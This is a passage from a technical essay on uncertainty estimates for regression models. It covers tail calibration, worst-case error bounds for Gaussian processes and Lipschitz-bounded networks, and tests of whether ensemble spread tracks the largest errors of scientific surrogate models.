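Ordinary calibration does not imply tail calibration, as another of their examples shows. Outcomes are uniform between 0 and 1, and the forecaster picks at random between predicting a uniform distribution from −1 to 1 and one from 0 to 2. The outcome always falls in the upper half of the first prediction and the lower half of the second. Over many forecasts, the outcomes' relative positions within the predictions spread evenly from 0 to 1, so every central prediction interval has exactly the right coverage. But outcomes exceed 0.99 only 1% of the time, while the average predicted probability of exceeding it is $(0.5\% + 50.5\%)/2 = 25.5\%$. As the threshold approaches 1, the ratio in the occurrence condition goes to 0 instead of 1. These forecasts err on the safe side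 by overstating the tail, but the coverage figures would not have revealed an error in either direction.

Allen and colleagues are concerned with extreme *outcomes*, such as heavy rain. Applied unchanged to a depth network, their thresholds would select the most distant surfaces. They would miss a wall at 2 m that the network places at 20 m, because the error is extreme but the true distance is ordinary. To test errors, the tester has to set $Y$ to the absolute error and $F$ to the distribution that the network's output implies for it. A standard deviation does not imply any particular distribution, so the tester also has to assume a shape, usually the Gaussian, and the test then evaluates the shape and the standard deviation together.

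Which conditions a test must check also depends on whether the threshold is in metres or in standard deviations. With a threshold of 10 m, for example, the predicted error distribution differs from input to input, so both conditions are needed. A network that reported the right set of standard deviations but assigned them to the wrong inputs could, like the misinformed forecaster, correctly predict the overall frequency of errors above 10 m and still understate their size. Standardized errors have the same predicted distribution for every input, and Allen and colleagues prove that the occurrence condition is then enough. The test only has to divide the observed frequency of standardized errors above $k$ by the predicted frequency.

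Suppose a network predicts the variance exactly but assumes Gaussian errors, when the errors follow a Student t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom. At $k = 2$, the ratio of actual to predicted frequency of errors beyond $k$ standard deviations is 0.89, so the network slightly overestimates how often they occur. The ratio is 5 at $k = 3$, 97 at $k = 4$, and more than 5,000 at $k = 5$. It grows without limit as $k$ increases, so the network fails tail calibration even though it passes any test of its variance. Allen and colleagues note that the choice of threshold is a compromise, because a higher threshold is closer to the tail but leaves fewer points to count. In a test of 1,000 points, about six of these errors would exceed 4 standard deviations and about three would exceed 5.

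As with marginal coverage, a network that reports the same distribution for every input can pass on average even if all its largest errors occur in fog. Splitting the test by visibility would expose this, though it would leave even fewer points in each tail. Even a network that passes in every part only predicts correctly how often errors of each size occur, which doesn't bound them. For example, Gaussian errors with correctly reported standard deviations pass both on average and in every part, but they can be arbitrarily large.

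## Kernel methods: when the standard deviation is a worst-case bound

For one family of predictors, *Gaussian process regression*, a short proof shows that a multiple of the predicted standard deviation bounds the error at every input. The multiple depends on a single number that describes how large and how rough the true function is, and most of the practical difficulty is in finding that number.

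### Gaussian processes, kernels and the function norm

A Gaussian process is a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. Its *kernel* $k(x,x')$ is the covariance between the values at $x$ and $x'$. A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel,

$$k(x,x') = \exp\!\left(-\frac{(x-x')^2}{2\ell^2}\right),$$

where $\ell$ is the *length scale*. Values at inputs much closer together than $\ell$ are almost equal, and values at inputs much further apart are nearly independent.

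To predict an unknown function $f$, an engineer treats it as a draw from such a process with mean zero and conditions on the observations. Suppose for now that these are exact, so that $y_i = f(x_i)$ at $n$ inputs. Let $K$ be the matrix of kernel values between the observed inputs, and $k_x$ the vector of kernel values between them and a new input $x$. The prediction and its variance are

$$\mu(x) = k_x^\top K^{-1} y, \qquad \sigma^2(x) = k(x,x) - k_x^\top K^{-1} k_x.$$

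The prediction is a weighted sum of the observations, with weights $w = K^{-1}k_x$. Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* that the variance depends on where the observations are but not on the observed values. With the same kernel and the same inputs, a function that varies gradually therefore gets the same standard deviation as one that varies sharply. Bounding the error requires other information about the function, which a norm provides.

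Every kernel defines such a norm. For a weighted sum of kernel bumps, $f = \sum_j c_j\,k(\cdot,z_j)$, it is

$$\|f\|^2 = \sum_{i,j} c_i c_j\,k(z_i,z_j).$$

These sums and their limits form the kernel's *reproducing kernel Hilbert space*. A function's norm grows with its height and roughness. With $\ell = 1$, a single bump of height 1 has norm 1. A function that climbs from 0 to 1 has a norm of at least 1.26 if it does so over one length scale, and at least 10 if it does so over a tenth of a length scale.

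### The proof

The norm comes from an inner product with $\langle k(\cdot,x), k(\cdot,z)\rangle = k(x,z)$. It follows that $f(x) = \langle f, k(\cdot,x)\rangle$ for every function in the space, so reading off the value at $x$ is the same as taking the inner product with a bump at $x$. The prediction error is then an inner product too:

$$f(x) - \mu(x) = f(x) - \sum_i w_i f(x_i) = \langle f, r_x\rangle, \qquad r_x = k(\cdot,x) - \sum_i w_i\,k(\cdot,x_i).$$

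By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its size is at most $\|f\|\,\|r_x\|$. Expanding the second factor and inserting $w = K^{-1}k_x$ gives

$$\|r_x\|^2 = k(x,x) - 2w^\top k_x + w^\top K w = k(x,x) - k_x^\top K^{-1}k_x = \sigma^2(x).$$

Hence

$$|f(x)-\mu(x)| \le \|f\|\,\sigma(x).$$

No smaller bound is possible, because the function $r_x/\sigma(x)$ has norm 1 and its error at $x$ is $\sigma(x)$. The standard deviation at $x$ is therefore the largest error at $x$ over all functions of norm at most 1.

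$\sigma(x)$ is usually read as an average, the root mean square error over random functions drawn from the process, given the observations. Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues (2018), in *Gaussian Processes and Kernel Methods*, plot functions of norm 1 and random draws. The functions of norm 1 stay within one standard deviation everywhere, while the random draws do so along about 68% of their length. The draws are also rougher, and for any kernel with an infinite-dimensional function space, they are so rough that their norm is infinite with probability one. An engineer who believes that the true function is a draw from the process therefore cannot use the worst-case bound.

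### One observation, and what it leaves open

With a squared-exponential kernel with $\ell = 1$ and a single observation at $x = 0$, the kernel value between the observed input and $x = 1$ is $e^{-1/2} \approx 0.607$. The predictive variance at $x = 1$ is therefore $\sigma^2(1) = 1 - e^{-1} \approx 0.632$, so $\sigma(1) \approx 0.795$. The error there is at most the true function's norm times $\sigma(1)$, which is 1.59 for a norm of 2 and 3.98 for a norm of 5.

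Suppose the observed value at $x = 0$ is 0, so that the prediction at $x = 1$ is also 0. The zero function fits the observation perfectly. So do the worst function of norm 2, which reaches 1.59 at $x = 1$, and the worst function of norm 5, which reaches 3.98. No calculation on this observation can distinguish these three functions.

Observations do put a floor under the norm, because every function that passes through them satisfies $\|f\|^2 \ge y^\top K^{-1}y$. If the engineer knows from elsewhere that the norm is at most $B$, the floor tightens the bound to

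$$|f(x)-\mu(x)| \le \sqrt{B^2 - y^\top K^{-1}y}\;\sigma(x).$$

With a norm limit of 2, an observed value of 1.2 reduces the multiple of the standard deviation from 2 to 1.6, and the error bound from 1.59 to 1.27. But no set of observations can put an upper limit on the norm, because the function can always have a narrow spike between them.

More observations shrink $\sigma(x)$, at a rate that depends heavily on the number of input variables $d$. For Matérn kernels, whose smoothness $\alpha$ is adjustable, the worst-case error on a regular grid of $n$ points falls as $n^{-\alpha/d}$. Kanagawa and colleagues cite a result that no other interpolation method can improve this rate over a whole cube. Halving the error takes about $2^{d/\alpha}$ times as many points. At $\alpha = 2.5$, that is 1.7 times as many with two inputs, 16 times with ten, and about a trillion times with a hundred. The guarantee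 is therefore far better suited to functions with few inputs, such as a friction curve or a drag coefficient, than to functions of an image.

### Noisy data and the scaling factor

When the observations contain noise, the formulas for $\mu$ and $\sigma$ use $K + \lambda I$ in place of $K$, where $\lambda$ is the noise variance that the engineer assumes. The noise can now push the prediction away from $f$, so the norm alone is no longer a large enough multiple. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021), in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, give one that is. Suppose that $\|f\| \le B$ and that the noise has tails no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation $R$. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

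$$|f(x)-\mu(x)| \le \beta\,\sigma(x) \quad \text{for all } x, \qquad \beta = B + R\sqrt{\ln\det(K+\bar\lambda I) + 2\ln(1/\delta)},$$

with $\bar\lambda = \max(1,\lambda)$. The probability concerns only the noise in the training data. The function $f$ is fixed, and the limit holds at every input at once, so a planner may search for the worst one.

The scaling factor $\beta$ grows with the norm limit, the size of the noise and the determinant, which increases as observations accumulate. It depends only weakly on $\delta$. In tests by Fiedler and colleagues, lowering $\delta$ from one in ten to one in ten thousand raised the average $\beta$ from 4.20 to 4.88. The dependence can be this weak because the condition on the noise rules out power-law tails, such as those of the Student t distribution, for which the multiple climbs steeply as $\delta$ falls.

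Older versions of the theorem replaced the determinant with an upper bound that was hard to compute and usually far too large. Control engineers instead picked a constant $\beta$ by hand, but as Fiedler and colleagues observe, this loses the guarantee they used the theorem to get.

Even the improved version can be loose when data are scarce. If the noise in the example above has $R = 0.2$, with $\lambda = 0.04$, $\delta = 1\%$ and the same norm limit of 2, then $\beta \approx 2.63$ and $\sigma(1) \approx 0.80$, so the error limit is 2.11. But under this kernel a function of norm 2 can never exceed 2 in size, even without data, so if the observed value is 0, the theorem adds no information beyond the norm limit.

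### Bounded noise and several outputs

A sharper result is available if the noise has a hard limit. Lahr, Scampicchio and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal uncertainty bounds for multivariate kernel regression under bounded noise*, assume a known kernel, a known norm limit $B$ and noise that stays within known limits, but no noise distribution at all. The noise may be biased, correlated or even chosen by an adversary. In the simplest case, where each measurement is off by at most $\bar w$, their scaling factor is

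$$\beta_\lambda^2 = B^2 + \sum_i \frac{\bar w^2}{\lambda_i} - y^\top (K+\Lambda)^{-1} y.$$

Here $\Lambda$ is a diagonal matrix of noise parameters $\lambda_i$, which can be chosen freely and are not properties of the noise. Any positive values give a valid interval, and minimizing over them gives the tightest limit the assumptions allow. In the running example, with an observed value of 0 and noise of at most 0.2, the limit on the error at $x = 1$ is 1.70, compared with 1.59 for an exact observation.

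The result also covers functions with several outputs, where bounding each output separately wastes information. For any direction $h$ in output space, such as the direction towards a wall, the true value of $h^\top f(x)$ exceeds the prediction by at most $\beta\sqrt{h^\top\Sigma(x)\,h}$, where $\Sigma(x)$ is the predicted covariance matrix. Lahr and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated quadrotor whose two acceleration components depend on its tilt, in wind that can blow harder horizontally than vertically. Solving the exact problem with a general convex solver took 0.7 seconds on average with 100 measurements, but about five minutes with 1,000. Because every choice of the noise parameters gives a valid bound, a controller can stop the minimization early and use a looser one.

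The assumptions are partly testable. If $\beta_\lambda^2$ is negative for even one choice of the parameters, then no combination of a function within the norm limit and noise within its limits could have produced the data, so at least one assumption is false. A positive value does not confirm the assumptions. In the running example, it is positive for both a norm of 2 and a norm of 5.

### A limit on the next measurement

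These bounds apply to the error in predicting $f(x)$. A limit on a new measurement at $x$ must also include that measurement's noise. If the noise is at most 0.2, the limit rises from 1.70 to 1.90.

The worst-case identity changes in the same way. In their 2018 review, Kanagawa and colleagues prove that with noise variance $\lambda$ the worst-case error at a new input is $\sqrt{\sigma^2(x)+\lambda}$. The worst case now ranges over sums, with a combined norm of at most 1, of a smooth function and isolated spikes, one for each input, that represent the noise. A spike at the new input does not affect observations elsewhere, so the extra $\lambda$ remains however many observations there are.

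### When the kernel or its length scale is wrong

The norm depends on the kernel, so a wrong kernel can invalidate any norm limit. The kernel $k(x,x') = xx'$, for example, defines a space that contains only straight lines through the origin. The squared-exponential kernel looks much more flexible, but its norm is extremely sensitive to the length scale. For the bump $\exp(-x^2/2a^2)$ and a kernel with $\ell = 1$, the Fourier formula for the norm gives

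$$\|f\|^2 = \frac{a^2}{\sqrt{2a^2-1}} \quad \text{if } a > 0.707,$$

and infinity otherwise. A bump 28% narrower than the kernel's own has a norm of 1.64, and one 30% narrower has an infinite norm. The prediction may still be good in the second case, but the theorem no longer limits its error.

Fiedler and colleagues tested this mistake in both directions. They generated 50 functions on the interval from −1 to 1, drew 10,000 noisy data sets of 50 points for each, and checked whether the bound held along the whole curve. The bound always held when the length scale was right, and also when the regression used 0.2 for functions with a true length scale of 0.5. When the regression used 0.5 for functions with a true length scale of 0.2, the bound failed more often than the permitted share $\delta$ for up to 13 of the 50 functions.

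| Permitted failure rate $\delta$ | Average $\beta$, correct length scale | Average $\beta$, length scale too long | Functions (of 50) that exceeded $\delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.20 | 3.88 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 4.45 | 4.16 | 6 |
| 0.001 | 4.67 | 4.41 | 12 |
| 0.0001 | 4.88 | 4.64 | 13 |

The scaling factor was smaller in the failing case, so an engineer could not have foreseen the problem from $\beta$ alone. The failures also depended on how the team built its test functions. The team found no excess failures when it used random sums of kernel functions, which is the usual method.

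A length scale that is too short is therefore the safer mistake, though not quite as safe as Fiedler and colleagues suggest. They state that the theorem holds unchanged in this case, but a function's norm can rise when the kernel's length scale gets shorter. A bump of width 2.5 has norm 1 under its own kernel and 1.36 under a kernel with $\ell = 1$. For each input variable, the norm limit has to grow by a factor of up to the square root of the ratio of the length scales. In their one-dimensional test this factor is 1.6, and the bound was evidently loose enough to cover it. With ten inputs and the same ratio, the factor would be 98.

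Fiedler and colleagues also offer a wider bound for the dangerous direction. It holds if the true kernel differs from the assumed one by at most $\varepsilon$ everywhere, and its extra terms grow with $\varepsilon$ and the number of observations. In the test where the original bound failed, the wider bound covered every function in every repetition. But the two kernels in that test differ by as much as 0.59, on a scale where 1 is the maximum, and the wider interval had an average width of about 95, which they describe as "some conservatism". If the test functions had norm 2, like the example in the paper's plot, they would always stay within an interval of width 4. To use the wider bound, an engineer also needs a value for $\varepsilon$, which means already knowing a good deal about the true kernel.

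Capone, Lederer and Hirche (2022), in *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications*, estimate the range of plausible length scales from the data instead. The usual practice is to pick the single length scale that makes the data most probable. With few observations, short and long length scales can fit the data about equally well, so the one picked may be too long. Capone and colleagues assume that the function is drawn from a Gaussian process whose length scales are drawn from a known prior distribution. They compute a region that contains the true length scales with, say, 95% probability given the data, and use the standard deviation for the shortest ones in it. To make the bound rigorous, they enlarge the multiple of the standard deviation with the same square root of length-scale ratios and with an added term, $2\|y\|/\sigma_n$, where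 $\sigma_n$ is the standard deviation of the noise. The added term allows for the change in the prediction itself. For 100 measurements of typical size 1 and a noise level of 0.1, it alone comes to 200 standard deviations.

Capone and colleagues accept that such values are impractical, and in their experiments they set the squared multiple to 2, which makes the limit about 1.4 standard deviations. They therefore tested the shorter length scale, not the theorem. If a Gaussian model were correct, its errors would exceed this limit in 16% of cases. On data from a robot arm with 21 inputs and 10,000 training points, errors exceeded it in 97% of cases with an ordinary Gaussian process and 1% with their version. On Boston house prices with 450 training points, the figures were 48% and 35%. They count violations by comparing the *measured* value with a multiple of $\sigma(x)$, without a separate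 noise term, so noise may account for some of the violations. The very large improvement on the robot data still suggests that a best-fit length scale can make the standard deviation almost meaningless as a limit.

The guarantee can be useful when its assumptions hold. Fiedler and colleagues applied theirs to a simulated mass on a spring with an unknown friction force, initially bounded only by ±7. After 100 measurements, the learned bound left the controller much more room to move while keeping its safety guarantee, with a failure probability of at most one in a thousand. The assumption held because the team had generated the friction curve from the kernel with a norm of 2. With this kernel, that assumption already narrows the bound on the force to ±4 before any measurements.

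### Neural networks with a known Lipschitz constant

The variance output of a neural network and the disagreement of an ensemble have no comparable identity. A worst-case bound for a network has to come from some other restriction on the truth, and the simplest is a limit on its slope. A function's *Lipschitz constant* $L$ is the most that its value can change per unit of distance between inputs. If $L$ holds for both the true function $f$ and the network $\hat f$, the error changes by at most $2L$ per unit of distance. With $\tau$ as the training input nearest to $x$, this gives

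$$|f(x)-\hat f(x)| \le 2L\,|x-\tau| + |f(\tau)-\hat f(\tau)|.$$

With $L = 3$, a training point 0.4 away and an error of 0.1 there, the error is at most 2.5. This bound grows with distance from the data, as the Gaussian process bound does. Engineers may find a limit on slope easier to reason about than a function norm, since physics sometimes limits how fast a force or a temperature can change.

Ataei, Dhiman and Khojasteh (2025), in *Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks*, tighten this bound with a network called K-DAREK. Its first stage is a set of small networks, one for each input variable. Training rescales their weights to cap each network's slope. The second stage consists of splines, which are polynomial pieces that meet at points called knots. Ataei and colleagues place the knots at selected training points, where they can measure the error. Between knots, a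 classical formula bounds a cubic spline's error using the fourth derivative of the function it approximates. The total bound is the spline's error plus the product of the first stage's error and the second stage's slope.

This bound assumes that the true function $f$ splits into two stages that match those of the network, each with its own share of the slope. A Lipschitz constant for $f$ limits only the overall slope, so it does not guarantee that such a split exists. The constant is also uncertain, because Ataei and colleagues estimate it from the training data. Exact data can show that a constant is too small, if two observations differ by more than it allows, but cannot show that it is large enough.

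Ataei and colleagues tested the effect of too small a constant on noisy samples of $10\cos x$. With the full constant, the true value lay outside the bound at 1.5% of test points, which they attribute to noise in the test data, and the bound's average width was 9.0. Halving the constant raised the violations to 6.6% and reduced the average width to 2.3. With a tenth of the constant, 44.5% of the points lay outside the bound, and the average width was 0.5. The root mean square error of the prediction was 0.58 in all three cases, so checking the network's accuracy would not have shown that the constant was too small.

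In another test, the models were fitted to 1,000 samples of $\cos x$, and each neural network had about 200 parameters. A Gaussian process's interval of three standard deviations missed the true value at 36% of test points, because the standard deviation had become tiny where the samples were dense. K-DAREK's bound had no violations, but its average width was 2.07. Since $\cos x$ always lies between $-1$ and $1$, predicting 0 everywhere with an error bound of 1 would also have had no violations, with a slightly smaller width of 2.

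Ataei and colleagues also used the bound for path planning in a simulation where one vehicle must reach a goal among others whose behaviour it does not know. A planner proposes a path, and a safety filter then makes the smallest change to the controls that avoids a collision for every motion of the other vehicles within the error bound. With K-DAREK, the average collision rate fell from 1.8% to 1.1%. The safety condition depends on the error bound and the Lipschitz constant being valid, but in this simulation, as in their other tests, they used an estimate of the constant.

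## Tests on held-out simulation data: do the largest errors carry the largest uncertainty?

For most neural networks, nobody knows a norm limit or a Lipschitz constant, so evidence about their largest errors has to come from tests. The cleanest tests use networks that imitate a slower computer program, which engineers call *surrogates*. For example, a chemist can compute the forces on a molecule's atoms from an approximation to quantum mechanics, or can train a network on a few hundred such computations and use it to predict the rest.

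A simulator run twice on the same input returns the same output, apart from small numerical inaccuracies, unlike the laser scanner that supplies a depth network's labels. The simulator's labels therefore contain practically no noise for a variance output to learn, and nearly all of the error comes from the surrogate. So in *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026) interpret the predicted variance as *model discrepancy*, the typical size of the error the network makes in reproducing the simulation.

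In these tests, the largest errors mostly came with high predicted uncertainty when the networks fitted the simulator well. The predicted uncertainty was a much less reliable measure of how large those errors were.

### How many of the largest errors a warning catches

Janssen, Branca and Buck (2026), in *Systematic selection of surrogate models for nonequilibrium chemistry*, trained neural networks as surrogates for a program that computes chemical reactions in interstellar gas. Each network predicts the temperature and the amounts of up to 37 chemical species at a chosen time, up to 10,000 years later, from their starting values. The amounts span up to 30 orders of magnitude, so their benchmark, CODES, measures errors on a logarithmic scale in *dex*. An error of 1 dex is a factor of ten, and 0.3 dex is a factor of two. The predicted uncertainty is the standard deviation of the predictions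 from an ensemble of five networks that differ only in their random seed.

The benchmark compares four network designs on four datasets. FullyConnected and MultiONet pass their inputs through ordinary fully connected layers. LatentNeuralODE and LatentPoly, which Janssen and colleagues call latent-evolution models, compress the chemical state into a few numbers, evolve those numbers over time and expand the result back into a full state.

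An error counted as catastrophic if it was above the 99th percentile for its design and dataset. Predictions were flagged in order of ensemble spread, starting with the most uncertain, to see how many catastrophic errors this caught. With both fully connected designs, flagging fewer than 20% of the predictions caught more than 80% of the catastrophic errors on every dataset. With the latent-evolution designs, catching as many required flagging far more predictions. Lowering the threshold to the 90th percentile gave the same pattern.

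Flagging 20% of the predictions at random would catch 20% of the catastrophic errors, so the fully connected ensembles are clearly better than chance at finding them. They also compare reasonably well with the perfect Gaussian model described earlier, which caught a little over 80% of the top 1% of errors by flagging 10% of the points. The correlation between spread and error was above 0.5 for both fully connected designs on all four datasets and reached 0.82 in one case. This is slightly above the 0.80 ceiling for Gaussian errors, which can happen when the labels are noise-free.

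Janssen and colleagues suggest recomputing flagged predictions with the original solver. If a warning flags 20% of the predictions and catches 80% of the catastrophic errors, at most one accepted prediction in 400 is catastrophic, compared with one in 100 without the warning. Earlier surrogates for such chemistry ran between 24 and 4,270 times as fast as a conventional solver, but recomputing a fifth of the predictions limits the overall speed-up to a factor of five.

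Flagging 20% of the amounts may mean recomputing more than 20% of the chemical states, because the error percentiles cover individual amounts but the solver has to compute all the species in a state together. If the flags cluster in the same states, the solver has to recompute 20% of the states, but if they fall independently on the 38 quantities in each state of the larger datasets, nearly every state contains at least one flag and has to be recomputed.

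The recall figures also don't show whether the warning catches the largest errors. For MultiONet on the 37-species "cloud" dataset, an error counts as catastrophic if it is at least 0.33 dex, about a factor of two. The largest error of a single MultiONet network on that dataset was 6.36 dex, a factor of more than two million. Missing this error would lower recall only as much as missing one of 0.4 dex. Janssen and colleagues tuned their networks to reduce the 99th-percentile error rather than the maximum, because they did not want to spend most of the effort on rare failures. The fallback to the solver is therefore the only protection against the largest errors.

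In *Outlier-detection for reactive machine learned potential energy surfaces*, Vazquez-Salazar, Käser and Meuwly (2025) trained networks to predict the energy of a small molecule, the *syn*-Criegee intermediate, during a reaction in which a hydrogen atom moves from one part of the molecule to another. They used 4,305 arrangements of the atoms for training and validation, and 33,402 for testing. Most of the ensembles' errors were close to zero, but some reached about 30 kcal/mol. Chemists usually regard an error of 1 kcal/mol as good accuracy.

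Researchers selected the 1,000 test structures with the largest predicted uncertainty, 3% of the test set, and counted how many of the structures with the largest errors were among them. With an ensemble of three networks, the selection contained 23 of the 25 structures with the largest errors (92%). It contained only 52% of the 1,000 with the largest errors, so 480 of the selected structures were outside that group. An ensemble of six networks did only slightly better.

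The two percentages differ so much partly because finding the 25 worst structures is easier than finding all of the 1,000 worst. The 25 only have to be somewhere among the ensemble's 1,000 most uncertain structures, whereas finding all of the 1,000 worst requires an exact match, including the many structures close to the cut-off. Finding the 25 worst matters more for a safety limit, and the ensemble of three missed two of them.

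Vazquez-Salazar and colleagues also found that none of their six models, including the two ensembles, assigned its largest uncertainty to the structure with its largest error. A planner that avoided only the most uncertain structure would still have encountered the worst error with every model.

### Errors that all members share

An ensemble can be badly wrong without disagreeing. The clearest case in CODES is LatentNeuralODE on the cloud dataset:

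| Design, cloud dataset | Mean error of one network (dex) | Mean error of the ensemble (dex) | Mean ensemble spread (dex) | Ensemble error divided by spread | Correlation of spread and error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiONet | 0.034 | 0.024 | 0.031 | 0.8 | 0.65 |
| FullyConnected | 0.035 | 0.054 | 0.111 | 0.5 | 0.80 |
| LatentPoly | 1.64 | 1.62 | 0.306 | 5.3 | 0.02 |
| LatentNeuralODE | 1.92 | 1.91 | 0.008 | 240 | 0.12 |

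The five LatentNeuralODE networks typically agreed to within 0.008 dex, or about 2%, but their average prediction was typically wrong by 1.91 dex, a factor of about 80. An engineer who treated three times that spread as the error limit would expect errors of at most 6%.

A short calculation explains how this happens. Write the prediction of member $m$ at some input as $f + b + d_m$, where $f$ is the true value, $b$ is the error that all members share, and $d_m$ is the member's own deviation, with mean zero and variance $\tau^2$. If the deviations are independent, the expected squared errors of one member and of the average of $M$ members are

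$$b^2 + \tau^2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad b^2 + \frac{\tau^2}{M}.$$

The spread of the members estimates only $\tau$. The shared error $b$ cancels out of every difference between members, so it can be arbitrarily large without changing the spread. Adding more members of the same kind improves the estimate of $\tau$ but leaves $b$ unchanged.

If some labelled data are available, the same formulas give a simple test for shared error. Averaging five networks divides the root mean square error by $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.2$ if they share no error, and leaves it unchanged if they share all of it. Averaging reduced LatentNeuralODE's mean error only from 1.92 to 1.91 dex, so the five networks shared almost all of their error. On another of the four datasets, averaging reduced MultiONet's mean error from 0.61 to 0.25 dex, a factor of 2.4, which is about what independent errors would give.

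Janssen and colleagues attribute the agreement to the design, whose strong built-in assumptions leave the members less room to differ. The tuned settings support this explanation. On the cloud dataset, tuning selected a LatentNeuralODE that compresses all 38 quantities into a single number before it evolves them. Five networks with the same bottleneck are likely to lose similar information and make similar errors. This is misspecification, or something very close to it. The small networks that Abbas and colleagues fitted to a wavy curve failed in the same way.

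Shared error also matters for much more accurate surrogates. Tangsali and colleagues at NVIDIA trained networks to predict the air pressure and friction on a car's surface from the car's shape. All the training cars were fastbacks, whose roofs slope down to the tail. The test set contained 100 other fastbacks, 100 notchbacks (which have a separate boot) and 100 estate cars. One of the methods was an ensemble of five networks.

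On the fastbacks, the relative error in pressure was 0.231 for the ensemble's first member and 0.208 for the average of all five. If the first member is typical, the formulas above give $b \approx 0.20$ and $\tau \approx 0.11$. About three quarters of a single network's mean squared error would then be shared by all five members, and the ensemble's error would be nearly twice its spread. On the estate cars, the errors were 0.304 for the first member and 0.280 for the ensemble. The ensemble's error was 35% larger than on the fastbacks, but the same calculation gives a spread only 18% larger. These are rough estimates from averages over many cars, but they suggest that the shared error, which the spread does not measure, grew more than the spread did on the unfamiliar shapes.

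Differences between members therefore matter more than their number. In the 2024 preprint of their study, Vazquez-Salazar and colleagues describe an ensemble of three pairs of networks, all with the same architecture and settings. The two networks in each pair trained on the same data and differed only in their starting weights, which may help to explain why six networks did little better than three. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneous ensemble enables a universal uncertainty metric for atomistic foundation models*, instead combined different existing pretrained models. They report that the resulting uncertainty closely followed the true errors and ranked structures reliably across a wide range of materials. Models of different designs are less likely to fail in the same way, but they can still share errors where their training data have the same gaps.

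In the hydrogen-transfer study, four of the six models had their largest error on the same structure, and the other two also predicted it badly. Yet the four models with the largest errors gave it a smaller uncertainty than the other two did. All six were versions of one network, PhysNet, but they estimated uncertainty in different ways.

The labels may be part of the problem. They came from MP2, a quantum-chemical method that starts from a single assignment of electrons to orbitals. Vazquez-Salazar and colleagues computed two standard diagnostics for the structures with the largest errors and found that several assignments matter in those structures, which MP2 does not capture. Repeating an MP2 calculation gives the same energy, so the labels have no noise, but for these structures the energy itself is doubtful. A network that reproduced it exactly would have zero test error and could still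 be wrong about the molecule. Every network trained on labels from the same simulator shares this error, and a held-out test with labels from that simulator cannot detect it.

### From a ranking to a limit

An uncertainty estimate can rank errors correctly without indicating their size. Vazquez-Salazar and colleagues tested one that, by construction, does not indicate size. The method fits a mixture of Gaussian distributions to the training data and scores a new structure by how improbable it is under that mixture. This score found the worst errors about as well as the ensembles did, and it was the best of the methods when only a few warnings were allowed. But it is not in units of energy, so no multiple of it is an error limit until someone compares it with measured errors.

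Their other estimates were in the right units but usually too small. In *deep evidential regression*, a single network predicts the parameters of a distribution over possible means and variances. One version found more than 80% of the 25 worst structures, slightly more than the ensemble of three. Yet its predicted variances were typically 10 to 100 times smaller than the squared errors, so a typical error was three to ten predicted standard deviations. It also gave high uncertainty mainly to structures whose energy it underestimated, so it tended to miss overestimates. The original version gave nearly the same uncertainty to every structure and found almost none of the worst.

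*Quality of uncertainty estimates from neural network potential ensembles* (Kahle and Zipoli, 2021) found that these ensembles are often overconfident and need separate calibration for each chemical system and network architecture.

Multiplying every predicted standard deviation by a constant can correct their typical size, but the same constant may not fit the tail. In the hydrogen-transfer ensembles, the predicted variances and squared errors had similar distributions for ordinary structures, but the variances fell off faster in the tail, so large squared errors were more common than large variances. A constant that is right for ordinary structures is then too small for the worst ones.

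Zaverkin, Holzmüller and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty-biased molecular dynamics for learning uniformly accurate interatomic potentials*, fitted the constant with the largest errors in mind. Their networks predict the forces on atoms, and a simulation moves the atoms according to these forces. One badly wrong force can push atoms into an arrangement that would not occur in nature. They therefore wanted to stop the simulation when the largest uncertainty among the atoms crosses a threshold, and they tested whether this value tracks the largest force error among them.

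The main test material was MIL-53(Al), a flexible porous crystal. One set of networks was trained on 45 structures, with five more used for calibration and for deciding when to stop training. Another set used 450 structures for training and 50 for the other two purposes. The test structures came from quantum-mechanical simulations at 600 K. The team repeated the comparison on a small molecule, alanine dipeptide, first with 29 training and 3 calibration structures, then with 461 and 51.

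Zaverkin and colleagues compared three uncertainty estimates. One was the spread of an ensemble of three networks. The other two need only one network and use its *gradient features*, which measure how strongly the predicted energy responds to a small change in each parameter. One is the distance between an atom's features and those of the nearest training atom, and the other applies a variance formula like the one for Gaussian processes. They then used conformal prediction to multiply each estimate by a constant, so that the error would exceed the scaled uncertainty for at most a chosen share (50% or 5%) of atoms like those in the calibration set.

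At the 50% level, the largest uncertainty in a structure was often below the largest force error. At the stricter 5% level, the largest uncertainty was at least as large as the largest error in most structures. If the force errors were Gaussian and the uncertainty estimates were correct up to a constant, moving from 50% to 5% would multiply that constant by 1.8. If the errors had heavier tails, the increase would be larger.

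This correction scales every structure's uncertainty by the same factor, so it does not improve the ranking. In the supplement, the largest uncertainty in a structure correlated less strongly with the largest error than the average uncertainty did with the average error. Some gap between these two correlations is normal even for a perfect uncertainty model, and heavy-tailed errors widen it.

The averages are a poor guide to safety even though they correlate better. If 99 atoms in a structure have force errors of 0.05 eV/Å and one has an error 100 times as large, 5 eV/Å, the average only doubles, to 0.10 eV/Å. Zaverkin and colleagues chose the maximum because a simulation could enter unphysical regions before an average rose noticeably.

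Comparing two maxima is still a weaker test than bounding the error of each atom, because the maxima can belong to different atoms. Suppose atom A has an uncertainty of 1.0 eV/Å and an error of 0.2, and atom B has an uncertainty of 0.1 and an error of 0.8. The structure passes the test because the largest uncertainty exceeds the largest error, even though the error on atom B is eight times its uncertainty. This may not matter for deciding when to stop a simulation, but it would matter for a controller that relies on the limit for atom B.

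The small calibration sets also weaken the guarantee. Atoms in the same structure are not independent, so five structures provide far fewer independent calibration points than they have atoms. If each structure counts as one point, conformal prediction needs at least 19 structures to guarantee 95% coverage with a finite limit. The good result with five structures is encouraging for this material, but the theory does not guarantee it for another.

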